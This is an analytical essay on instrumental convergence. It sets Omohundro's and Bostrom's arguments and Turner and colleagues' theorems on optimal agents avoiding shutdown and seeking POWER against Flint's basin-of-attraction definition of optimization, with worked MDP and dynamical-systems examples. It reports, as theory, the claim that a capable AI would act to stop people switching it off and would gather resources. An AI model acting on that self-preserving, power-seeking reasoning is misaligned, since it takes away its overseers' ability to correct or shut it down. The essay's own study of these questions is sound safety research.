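# What power-seeking theorems assume, and how much of it basin-of-attraction definitions of optimization supply

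## The question and the basic terms

Instrumental convergence is the idea, in artificial intelligence, that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps. The usual examples are gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine built to play chess and one built to prove theorems have different goals, but both would do better with more computing power, and neither can pursue its goal after being switched off.

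Two lines of work bear on whether machines would behave this way. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about agents that always choose the best available course of action. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep a range of options open. Alex Flint and others have defined optimization as a physical system moving toward a small set of outcomes from many starting points, and continuing to do so when something disturbs it.

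If a system reliably steers its part of the world to some outcome, does it follow that the system will gather resources and resist anyone who tries to stop it? We call that behaviour expansion, which means acquiring resources, control or protection beyond what the system began with. Reliable steering and expansion often appear together in discussions of AI risk. Whether steering leads to expansion depends on what the power-seeking theorems assume and how much of that a definition of optimization like Flint's already contains.

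### The instrumental convergence thesis

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) gives an early statement of the argument. It describes "drives", which are tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of his presentation of that paper, uses a chess-playing robot as the example. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. A robot that has been turned off plays no more chess, so it would assign a very low value to any action that lets people turn it off, and Omohundro concluded that it would act strongly to stop them. He also argued that resources such as space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including playing chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro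 2016) restates the self-protection argument as a single conditional about chess.

Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by their own preferences. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove flaws of this kind, provided the repair does not take too many resources. Omohundro argued that a system that keeps removing them approaches an agent that maximizes expected utility, which means it assigns a number to every outcome and acts to make the probability-weighted average of those numbers as high as possible. His claims about drives therefore apply to systems at or near that limit, and less obviously to every system that can complete a task.

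Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

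Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things a person wants, but people don't have a drive to do it. The thesis concerns reasons of this sort and does not assume a survival instinct.

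He argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it places no value on its own survival as such, because in many scenarios it can make success more likely by still being around later. An agent whose goal did not concern the future would have no such reason.

Bostrom based his argument about resource acquisition on technology. Once an agent can turn generic matter and energy into almost anything, having more of them helps with almost any goal. Extra resources can also go into backup systems and defences. But the investment may often not be worth making for agents that lack an easy way to acquire or convert resources, and the same may also be true for agents that compete with others of similar strength. The phrase "a wide range of situations" in the thesis therefore does not mean every situation.

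Bostrom's sentence contains two claims, the second inferred from the first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad points out that several later writers state only Goal Realization when they define instrumental convergence. Adam Bales and colleagues, for example, define it as the claim that subgoals such as resisting shutdown are useful for achieving many final goals.

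Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. This does not imply that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may not pursue something that is useful to it, or may pursue it only up to a point. Inferring that an agent will pursue something because it is useful requires a further premise about how the agent weighs what it wants and how it chooses.

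### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues work with a standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give, for each state and action, the chance of ending up in each possible next state. In the notation of MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a set of course notes, the transition model is

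$$T(s,a,s') = \Pr(S_t = s' \mid S_{t-1} = s,\ A_{t-1} = a)$$

which is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the fact that only the present state and action matter to these probabilities. How the agent came to be there makes no difference.

In a simple example, a robot starts in a hall and can enter one of two rooms. The left room is one step away, and the right room is two steps away, through a passage. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there for good. The model has four states (hall, passage, left room, right room), and the robot's only choice is whether to go left or right from the hall. Every move succeeds with certainty. If the left door stuck one time in ten, the transition probabilities for "go left" would be 0.9 for the left room and 0.1 for staying in the hall.

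A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Here only two policies are worth distinguishing, "in the hall, go left" and "in the hall, go right".

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it fully specifies the agent's goal. (The MIT notes assign rewards to pairs of a state and an action, which is also common.) Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the left room, 2 for each step in the right room, and 0 in the hall and passage. Going right brings a larger reward after a longer wait, and the model does not yet specify how to weigh the reward against the delay.

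The discount rate $\gamma$ settles that. It is a number from 0 to 1 by which the model multiplies reward for each step of delay, so that a reward of 1 counts as $\gamma$ if it arrives one step from now, $\gamma^2$ if it arrives two steps from now, and so on. For $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, the totals for the two policies are

$$\text{left: } \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{right: } 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

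Going right gives the higher total exactly when $2\gamma^2$ exceeds $\gamma$, which means when $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are 9 for left and 16.2 for right. At $\gamma = 0.3$ they are about 0.43 and 0.26, so the robot does better to go to the nearer room. An agent with $\gamma$ near 1 is called far-sighted because a delay of a few steps barely reduces the value it places on a reward.

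An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in total discounted reward. Which policy is optimal depends on the discount rate, as the two totals show, and on the reward function. Swapping the rooms' rewards, so that the left is worth 2 and the right 1, makes going left optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1, though the building stays the same. Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary the reward function to find out which actions are optimal for more reward functions than their alternatives.

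Such a model represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Both rooms in the example are terminal states, though nothing about them suggests a machine being off. A reward function can assign a terminal state any reward, including the highest. No aversion to shutdown is therefore built into the model, and any tendency to avoid it must follow from the mathematics.

### Dynamical systems, attractors and basins

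The definitions in Flint's tradition draw on a different branch of mathematics, dynamical systems theory. A dynamical system is a set of possible configurations together with a rule for how the configuration changes over time. This set is called the configuration space (physicists often say state space or phase space). For a ball in a valley, a configuration might be the ball's position and velocity, and the rule comes from gravity, friction and the shape of the ground.

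To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the valley is full of treacle so thick that the ball never builds up speed and creeps downhill at a rate equal to the slope. Position alone then describes the configuration. Let the height of the ground be $x^2$, where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the lowest point. The slope is $2x$, so the ball moves according to $dx/dt = -2x$, and a ball that starts at $x_0$ is at $x_0 e^{-2t}$ after time $t$. A ball that starts at 3 is at about 0.41 after one unit of time. If someone then moves it to 5, the ball is delayed but still creeps toward the same lowest point, and after another unit of time it is at about 0.68.

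An attractor is a configuration, or a set of configurations, that a system tends toward from many different starting points and stays near after a slight disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. The glossary entry *basin of attraction* on Complexity Explorer, a Santa Fe Institute teaching site, compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point, which corresponds to the attractor.

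In the treacle valley the basin is the whole line. Most systems of interest have more than one basin, so the boundaries between them matter. For example, ground with height $(x^2-1)^2$ has two valleys, with low points at $-1$ and $1$, and a ridge between them at 0. A ball released anywhere to the right of the ridge ends at 1, and one released anywhere to the left ends at $-1$. If a ball at 0.8 is moved to 0.2, it still ends at 1, but if it is moved to $-0.2$, it settles in the other valley and stays there. So "robust to disturbance" always means robust to disturbances of a particular kind and size.

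If the ball rolls with light friction instead of through treacle, it can overshoot and cross ridges before it comes to rest. Duke University's *A Rolling Ball System* explains that on a surface with several low points, even a little uncertainty about the starting conditions can make it very hard to predict which low point the ball will end up in. The basins still exist, but nobody can identify them just by looking at the landscape.

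This description specifies where the ball ends up and the starting places that lead there, but it doesn't mention an agent. An MDP always separates the agent, which chooses, from its environment, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* takes to be everything outside the agent. The ball has no alternatives to choose among and no reward function to rank them by.

### What each framework states

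The theorems compare actions across many possible goals. They show that, in a given environment, one action is optimal for more reward functions than another. The basin definitions classify a single physical system by whether it reaches certain target configurations from a given set of starting configurations, despite given disturbances.

The difference corresponds to the two halves of Bostrom's thesis. Turner and colleagues start near Goal Realization, with POWER, which measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. They then draw conclusions about behaviour by assuming that the agent follows an optimal policy. This rules out the gap that Thorstad points to by assumption, since one reward function contains everything the agent cares about and the agent always does what serves that function best. A basin definition starts from behaviour. It describes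 where a system goes, but not what would have helped it get there or whether it would take such help if the chance arose.

The theorems rely on five assumptions. The agent is optimal. In the results that apply most widely, including those on shutdown, it is also far-sighted, with a discount rate at or close to 1. There is a distribution over reward functions, or at least a collection of variants of one reward function, so that "most" has a meaning. The environment has a symmetry in which the options on one side of a choice include a copy of the options on the other. In later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, retargetability replaces optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its parameters can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Flint uses "retargetability" for a different property, the possibility of giving a physical system a new target by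 making a microscopic change to it.

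## Optimizing systems defined by a basin of attraction

Alex Flint set out his definition in a 2020 essay, *The ground of optimization*. He wanted one concept to cover both a computer program solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house. His concept is very close to that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, as he acknowledges.

### The definition clause by clause

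Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency despite perturbations.

The system is physical and includes both the thing being changed and whatever is changing it. It is closed except for occasional perturbations from outside. In the house example, Flint imagines a sealed chamber that holds the builders, their food and beds, a power source, the materials and the blueprint. For a program, he insists that the configuration is the physical state of the whole computer, since the number being computed does nothing by itself.

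The target set may have one member or many. For the house, it contains every arrangement of the materials that forms a building matching the design. The definition allows a perturbation to change which member the system reaches.

The basin must be larger than the target set. Flint uses this requirement to rule out an example from Daniel Filan, who pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules in a small region. A capped bottle keeps in the water it already holds, but it doesn't bring back a molecule moved outside. Its basin and target set are the same, so it doesn't count as an optimizer under Flint's definition.

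The system must also evolve toward the target set under the ordinary laws of physics, and keep doing so if something disturbs it along the way. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. The builders would not recover if their own atoms were scrambled, but the definition doesn't require robustness to every disturbance. Every basin has an edge, and Flint says a system pushed past it "dies".

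A sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so no system stays in its target set forever. Flint suggests amending the definition, either by assuming an external power source or by requiring the tendency only up to some time $T$. His stated definition includes neither amendment.

### The square-root program

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It does so by minimizing $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2 = 2$. The program stores a current estimate $x$, works out the slope of the function at that point, which is $4x(x^2-2)$, and moves the estimate a small distance downhill:

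$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

At a first guess of 1, the slope is $-4$, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the slope is almost zero.

Suppose that when the estimate reaches 1.3, someone uses a debugger to change it to 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later steps bring it down to about 1.414. The interference changes the intermediate values and the number of steps, but not the answer. Most software doesn't behave like this. Overwriting a variable in a running web server is likely to crash the server or make it return a wrong result.

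The program Flint prints has a smaller basin than the one he describes, which is every number the computer can store in that variable. An estimate of $-1$ moves to $-1.004$ and ends at $-\sqrt{2}$, so negative starting points are in the basin only if the target set includes both roots. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, and the program stops there. Large estimates overshoot. From 30 the next estimate is about $-78$, then about 1,800, and the estimates keep growing until the computer can't store them. The limit for starting points is about 22.4, where each step reverses the sign of the estimate and leaves its size unchanged.

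The program is also robust only to changes in its estimate, which it corrects after someone tampers with it. If someone sets the step size to zero, the estimate never moves again, and nothing in the code reacts to the change. The program can't prevent either kind of tampering, and the definition doesn't require it to.

### Systems that pass and systems that fail

A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system as long as it stays round. If someone turns it into a cube, it won't roll to the bottom.

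Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. The target set is the same, but the system can now recover from many more kinds of perturbation. It also has new weaknesses, since cutting a wire or flipping one bit in the robot's memory may disable it. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end and the ball with a robot further along.

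One of Flint's examples is a tree growing in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The target set is every arrangement in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin includes any arrangement with a viable tree or seed. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not its tendency to grow, and a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. He says that no man-made system gathers and uses resources as flexibly as a tree does.

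A tree and a ball in a valley are both optimizing systems, but only the tree expands, in the modest sense of taking in water and minerals it didn't start with. The definition therefore can't by itself imply resource acquisition. The tree's behaviour is also hard to describe as acquisition in Flint's terms, because the soil and water are already inside the closed system, which gains nothing when the roots absorb them. Saying that the tree acquired resources requires separating it from its surroundings, which the definition doesn't do.

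Flint gives two examples of systems that fail. If someone moves one of the balls bouncing around a billiard table, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it enters a new orbit and has no tendency to go back to the old one. (Elsewhere in the essay he lists a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle inside a target set, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

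Both verdicts depend on the target set and on where one draws the boundary of the system. A staff member at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made this point in comments on the essay. Atmospheric drag slowly brings a satellite down, so it behaves like the ball in the valley if the target is "wreckage on the Earth's surface". If the system includes thrusters that correct the satellite's course, the original orbit is also a target. On a billiard table with no friction, the balls would tend to end up in the pockets. A claim that something is an optimizing system therefore needs to specify both a target set and a boundary.

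### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three measures of optimizing systems. One is robustness, which is the number of dimensions in which the system can be perturbed and still tend toward its target configurations, and the size of the perturbations it can absorb. For example, a self-driving car can recover from being moved to another part of the road, but probably not from changes to critical code in its computer.

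Duality is the extent to which one can distinguish the part of a system that does the optimizing (the engine) from the part being optimized (the object). A robot moving a vase has high duality because the robot is clearly the engine and the vase the object. Such a system usually copes better with changes to the vase than with changes to the robot. A tree has low duality because its DNA can't be singled out as the engine. DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree, and damaging the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree's growth.

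Flint uses duality to answer another of Filan's examples. A person who is trying to make money needs a working liver, which raises the question of whether the liver is an optimizer of income. Flint replies that the person together with the economy is an optimizing system and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He sees no reason to expect an answer about which part does the optimizing, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan later commented that he would call the liver an optimizer of its own bodily functions, though not of income.

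Duality is a poor test for the presence of an AI, as Flint agreed when a reader raised the point. A well-built AI might survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data. It would then lack the brittleness he associates with an engine, but it would still plainly be the part that changes everything else.

His third property is retargetability by a microscopic change, or physical retargetability for short. The altered system must still be an optimizing system.

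The definition requires some robustness, without specifying how much, but it does not require duality or physical retargetability. A tree qualifies with almost no duality, and a ball in a valley qualifies even though no microscopic change will generally send it to a different part of the valley. Learning that something is an optimizing system therefore reveals nothing about whether it contains an agent or whether anyone could easily redirect it.

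### Yudkowsky's measure of improbability

Flint contrasts his approach with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) looked at how improbable an outcome is. Yudkowsky starts with an agent's preference ordering over outcomes. He considers the outcome that actually occurred and the probability that something at least as good, by that ordering, would have come about without the agent. The lower the probability, the more optimization has taken place. In bits, the amount is

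$$-\log_2 \Pr(\text{an outcome at least this good arises by chance})$$

Suppose a shelf of books has 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and a librarian likes four of them best. The probability that a random arrangement is one of those four is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so if the books end up in one of them, the librarian has exerted 8 bits of optimization.

The two approaches can disagree. If the librarian arranges the books and leaves for good, the arrangement still scores 8 bits, but nobody will repair it after the next person takes a book down, so the shelf without the librarian isn't an optimizing system on Flint's definition. The ball in the valley does meet Flint's definition, even though its final position isn't improbable, since it reaches the bottom from almost anywhere without an agent's help.

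Yudkowsky's measure also requires an agent, or at least its preferences. Flint's definition requires only a system and a target set, so it is easier to apply to trees and thermostats, but it leaves out the ranking of outcomes that an argument about the agent's reasons would start from.

### Refinements in the Game of Life and the Dovetail wiki

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) applies these ideas to John Conway's Game of Life, where the physics is fully known. The game is played out on a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. The grid is therefore a deterministic dynamical system.

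The post separates a pattern of cells from its context, meaning the rest of the board. A "mask" marks which cells belong to the pattern at the start, and then the board runs. A target is a property, which is a set of board states. To test robustness, one places the same pattern in different contexts and checks whether the board still comes to have the property. Perturbations come from other live cells on the board, so an experimenter doesn't need to alter cells during the run. One pattern the post considers is an "eater", a small arrangement that can absorb certain other patterns when they run into it and then return to its own shape.

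This brings back a division between a system and its surroundings, but only at the first moment. It also clarifies what "how robust" means, because one can enlarge or shrink the set of contexts and check whether the pattern still succeeds.

The post originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since small groups of live cells die out and leave it empty again. The example was later withdrawn because the same reasoning would count any finite pattern, which is equally robust to stray cells that would have died anyway. Recovering from a perturbation therefore shows little about a pattern if the perturbation would have disappeared without it. One reader accepted counting such patterns and suggested treating regions that can't affect each other as separate optimizing systems.

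Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, says in a wiki page, *Defining optimization*, that no formal definition of optimization is currently accepted and that finding one is a core research problem for the group. One remaining difficulty is that, after the fact, anyone can claim that a system was optimizing for exactly what happened. The group doesn't think this is a serious challenge, but it expects a good definition to explain why it isn't.

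Ergodic systems pose another difficulty because their trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space, so they can't settle permanently in a small region. Yet physical systems that may be ergodic contain plenty of apparent optimization. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory, which is close to Flint's idea of adding a time $T$. Dovetail also accepts that simple attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and reserves "agents" for the more interesting class.

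### Objections and replies

A review published with *The ground of optimization* argues that the perturbation clause is redundant, because a system that heads for its target from every point in the basin will still do so after a disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The review concludes that Flint has restated the standard notion of an attractor. This seems right for a single disturbance, but repeated disturbances can keep a system from its target without pushing it out of the basin. For example, a ball never reaches the bottom if someone carries it back up the slope every few seconds. The clause doesn't specify how often disturbances may occur, but it would add something to the definition if it did.

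The same review's more damaging criticism is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system need only do so in one. Without that distinction, according to the review, a pandemic and runaway global warming would count as the same kind of risk as AI. Flint partly conceded this in replies to other readers. Asked about Ramana Kumar's example of a large black hole placed in a galaxy, he agreed that it qualifies as an optimizing system and said that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

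Several people objected to the word "small". The commenter from the Applied Physics Laboratory noted that Flint gives no criterion for the sizes of the basin and the target set. Another reader wondered whether a target set with just one configuration fewer than the whole space would qualify. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* adds a problem about infinite spaces. A square-root algorithm may take any positive number to a narrow interval around the root, but that interval contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line. Comparing lengths instead of counting points would distinguish the two, but one would then have to justify using length. Flint answers that the ratio of the two sizes gives a degree of optimization, which is zero when the sets are equal. That is a reasonable start, but it still requires a way to measure size.

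One reader observed that a metal bar that is hot at one end evens out to a uniform temperature, and that it does so from almost any starting pattern of heat. The bar therefore seems to have a large basin and a tiny target set. An argument Flint makes about the universe as a whole might exclude the bar from the optimizing systems. He argues that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because the maximum-entropy states it tends toward make up nearly all of its possible configurations. The same is true of the bar at a given total energy, if one counts arrangements of atoms.

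But counting arrangements of atoms may exclude the tree as well. Another reader argued that entropy rises when a mushroom grows in a sealed box, so a grown mushroom and its waste heat have more possible microscopic arrangements than the spores and soil did. The target set would then be larger than the basin. Including living things requires describing configurations more coarsely, by features such as height and shape. But a coarse description of the bar, by its temperature at each point, includes the bar too. Until someone gives a principled way to choose the configuration space, Dovetail's decision to accept boring optimizers seems more consistent than trying to exclude the bar while keeping the tree.

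Another complaint is that "evolves toward" is undefined. One reader argued that either the system must reach the target set, or there must be some measure of distance that shows it getting closer. If all the configurations are going to be ranked anyway, the reader suggested, the definition could drop the target set and treat optimization as a robust tendency for a utility function to increase. This would also cover goals with no end state, such as Flint's own example of a person making money, where he notes that a bank balance has no upper limit.

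Flint replied that whatever a system does is an improvement under some ranking, so every system would count as optimizing. Requiring the ranking to be simple might help, but he thought this "quite dicey". He wanted the definition to pick out systems that "get back on track" when pushed. After some discussion, he came to think that a version based on rankings was possible, provided someone found a measure that scores a system zero when its ranking places all configurations equally.

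The last objection concerns systems that only preserve the status quo. A reader imagined a highly capable AI whose sole goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone disturbs the pieces. This AI would never return disturbed pieces to their position, so the basin is no larger than the target set and the system fails the definition, as the capped bottle does. It might qualify if the target set also required that no hand be reaching for the pieces, because an AI that blocked a hand would then move the system from outside the target set to inside it. The original definition leaves the choice of target set to the observer. It fits systems that repair damage more naturally than systems that prevent it, although resisting being switched off is a kind of prevention.

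### What the definition does not mention

Flint's definition makes no reference to the following:

- Actions. Configurations follow one another under the laws of physics, and no part of the system has to choose anything.
- Alternatives. The basin contains the starting points that lead to the target set, but the definition is silent on what else the system could have brought about from the same starting points.
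- Rewards. A configuration is either in the target set or outside it. No number is attached to it, and the route the system takes makes no difference.
- Other goals. There is one target set, and no collection of other possible targets over which one could say what "most" of them would favour.
- Time limits. A system that takes a thousand years to reach its target set qualifies as fully as one that takes a second, unless one adopts Flint's optional time $T$.

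## What the optimal-policy theorems prove

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows its current state.

Two of the paper's results concern keeping options open, and both hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. In version 8, Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, and Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. Both proofs swap rewards between one side of a choice and the other.

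### An environment with two sides and a shutdown state

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start state, the agent has three actions. One leads directly to shutdown, a terminal state. Another leads left, through an entrance, to either of two connected states, which we can call the left room and the left annex. The agent can stay in the left room indefinitely or step into the annex, but from the annex it must return to the room on the next step. The third action leads right, through another entrance, to a right room and a right annex, where the agent can stay in either state or move freely between them. Once the agent has gone left or right, it can't return to the start, and every move succeeds with certainty.

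Every option the agent has on the left has a counterpart on the right. The only difference between the two sides is that the agent can stay in the right annex but not in the left one.

### Visit distributions and optimal value

To compare options exactly, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which records how much discounted time the policy spends in each state. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, the entry for state $s'$ is

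$$f^{\pi,s}(s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(\text{the agent is in } s' \text{ at step } t)$$

The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, because every step adds its full weight to some state. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the total is 2. If an agent starts in the left room and stays there, the entry for that room is 2. If it alternates between the room and the annex, the room's entry is about 1.33 and the annex's is about 0.67.

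Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding up the results gives the policy's total discounted reward. The optimal value of a state, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, is the largest total that any policy can achieve from there:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}(s)} \sum_{s'} f(s')\,R(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of all visit distributions available from $s$. Suppose the reward is 0.3 in the left room and 0.9 in the left annex. At $\gamma = 0.5$, staying in the room has a value of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, and alternating between the room and the annex has a value of $1.33 \times 0.3 + 0.67 \times 0.9 = 1$, so the optimal value of the left room is 1.

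The set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ depends on the environment and the discount rate, but not on the reward function. So we can say that one state offers more options than another by comparing their sets of visit distributions, without specifying a goal.

Some members of $\mathcal{F}(s)$ make no difference to what an agent can achieve. On the right side, alternating between the room and the annex is never strictly best, because the agent could always do at least as well by settling in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. Alternating is dominated on the right but not on the left, where it is the only way to keep collecting the annex's reward. Turner and colleagues also show that the same visit distributions are non-dominated at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Given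 a reward function and its optimal policies at one rate, they construct a different reward function that has exactly the same optimal policies at another rate.

### POWER

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for the podcast AXRP (2021), described his research as analysing AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. POWER turns that range into a number. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions with bounded rewards, it is

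$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. For each reward function, the agent follows the policy that is best for it.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could score highly only because the distribution tends to give it a high reward, even if the agent had no choices there.

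The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total discounted future reward into a weighted average. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the factor divides by this sum, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, suppose an agent has been shut down, shutdown has a reward of 0.8 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The optimal value is $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. Subtracting the present reward leaves 7.2, and multiplying by $0.1/0.9$ gives 0.8, the reward the agent will receive on every future step.

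The formula is undefined when the discount rate is 0 or 1, so Turner and colleagues define POWER there by taking the limit as the rate approaches each value. They prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, which guarantees that these limits exist.

Now suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state receives that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the right room can settle in the better of two places from the next step onward. The larger of two independent uniform numbers averages 2/3, so the right room has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

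The left room takes a little more work. Let $x$ be its reward and $y$ the reward of the left annex. Staying gives $x$ on every future step. Alternating gives $y$, then $x$, then $y$ again, and the weighted average of that sequence is $(y + \gamma x)/(1+\gamma)$. The agent takes whichever is greater, and a single expression covers both cases:

$$\frac{\max(x,y) + \gamma x}{1+\gamma}$$

Since $\max(x,y)$ averages 2/3 and $x$ averages 1/2, the POWER of the left room is

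$$\frac{2/3 + \gamma/2}{1+\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ this is $0.9167/1.5$, or about 0.61. The same method gives the values for the left annex, where the agent's next step is always back to the room.

| State | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left annex | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Left room | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
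| Right room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A short-sighted agent in the left room is almost as well off as one in the right room, because either can choose the better of two rewards on the next step. The gap widens as later steps gain weight, because an agent that enters the left annex can't stay there.

The POWER of the left room and that of the left annex converge, which illustrates a general result. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A step that a far-sighted agent can immediately undo therefore barely changes its POWER. Large differences in POWER come from moves that are slow, uncertain or impossible to reverse, such as entering the shutdown state.

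Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment, an older measure from information theory. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe $n$ steps later. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about at that time. Using the measure requires choosing $n$, and in one of their examples empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. In another, two environments have equal empowerment at every $n$, although the agent can choose its intermediate and later states independently in only one of them. POWER is higher in that environment because it accounts for the whole path.

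POWER also counts options that an agent would never find. Somebody buying a lottery ticket has a policy available that picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct an environment with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of them lead from the starting point to a state from which two final states are easy to reach. The other half lead to a state from which nearly every action leads to the same final state, but one action leads to a second final state and one to a third. This state has more POWER for most distributions because the agent can reach three final states from it instead of two. But an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never discover the two actions that lead elsewhere, so in practice it could do more from the first state.

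A variant of POWER assumes that the agent follows the best policy it knows instead of the best policy there is. Consider an environment with five final states, three of them easy to find, with independent uniform rewards and no discounting. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2. If it can navigate to the three easy states, it scores 3/4, and if it can reach all five, it scores 5/6, which is its POWER in the original sense. An agent can therefore gain this kind of power by learning, without changing its environment.

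### Copies, orbits and "most"

The table assumes that every state's reward has the same distribution. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on this assumption, since a suitably chosen goal can make either of two states the better one. For example, an agent that cares only about the left room does better on the left. The propositions therefore concern what happens when you reassign a reward function's values among states.

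A permutation rearranges which states get which rewards. For example, rewards of 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to three states in six ways. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. With eight states and eight different rewards, an orbit contains 40,320 reward functions. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by permuting the states in every reward function it might generate. If the distribution treats all states alike, as the uniform one does, permuting the states doesn't change it, so its orbit has one member.

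An involution is a permutation that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest where they are, so applying it twice changes nothing. In the example, the relevant involution swaps the two entrances, the two rooms and the two annexes, and leaves the start and shutdown states fixed.

One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if an involution turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The swap turns staying in the left room into staying in the right room, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right, so the right room's options contain a copy of the left room's. The reverse is false because the swap would turn moving to the right annex and staying there into moving to the left annex and staying there, which the environment doesn't allow.

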